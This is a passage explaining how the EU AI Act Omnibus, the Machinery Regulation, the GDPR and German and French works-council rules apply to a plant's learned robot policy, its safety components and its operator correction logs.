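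The European Union's Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where few articles apply directly. Articles 14 and 15 do not apply directly to machinery, so the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules for other products now start on that same date instead of in August 2027. For the uses that the Act lists separately, such as software for managing workers, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026.

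| Software | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion policy, with separate safety functions | General requirements, plus those for self-evolving behaviour if the policy counts as such | Not high-risk |
| Learned model that detects people and slows the robot | Outside assessment from January 2027 if it counts as self-evolving | If high-risk, matching requirements follow through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 |
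| Software that rates operators from the correction log | Not covered | High-risk, with direct duties from December 2027 |

The plant must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with the insertion policy, even though the policy isn't high-risk.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the arrangement for leaving AI safety components in machinery without AI-specific duties for two years. Rules on training data and quality management for AI are indeed missing in the meantime, but the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour start in January 2027, so the gap is smaller than the article suggests. Until the new requirements have their own standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. A plant that releases a learned safety component before 2028 would do well to follow Articles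 14 and 15(4) of the AI Act voluntarily, since it will probably have to meet similar requirements later.

### Logs that identify operators

The Omnibus leaves data protection law in place. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an operator code is still personal data as long as the plant holds the list that links codes to names. Deleting the code may not make the data anonymous, since the time of a takeover identifies the operator if only one person works at the cell per shift.

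The plant therefore has to tell operators what it uses the log for, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Consent is a weak legal basis, since an employee can rarely refuse an employer freely. Systematic monitoring of employees often also requires a data protection impact assessment before it begins. The engineer needs to know who made each correction while checking whether operators agree, but not for years afterwards. The five-year software log doesn't require the names of operators who took over the robot. Sound needs particular care because a microphone that picks up scraping connectors may also record conversations. A contact sensor on the fixture would pick up the scraping but very little speech.

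In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which represent employees within a company, a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so a correction log with operator codes and times almost certainly qualifies. The employer needs the works council's agreement before switching on the log, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. In France, the employer has to inform and consult the employees' committee but doesn't need its approval.

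Estimating operators' error rates to weight their corrections in training serves a different purpose from using those rates to assess the operators. The AI Act classes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and from December 2027 an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using it. A works agreement can separate the two uses by banning correction data from appraisals, naming the person who holds the list of codes, and setting a date for deleting the list.
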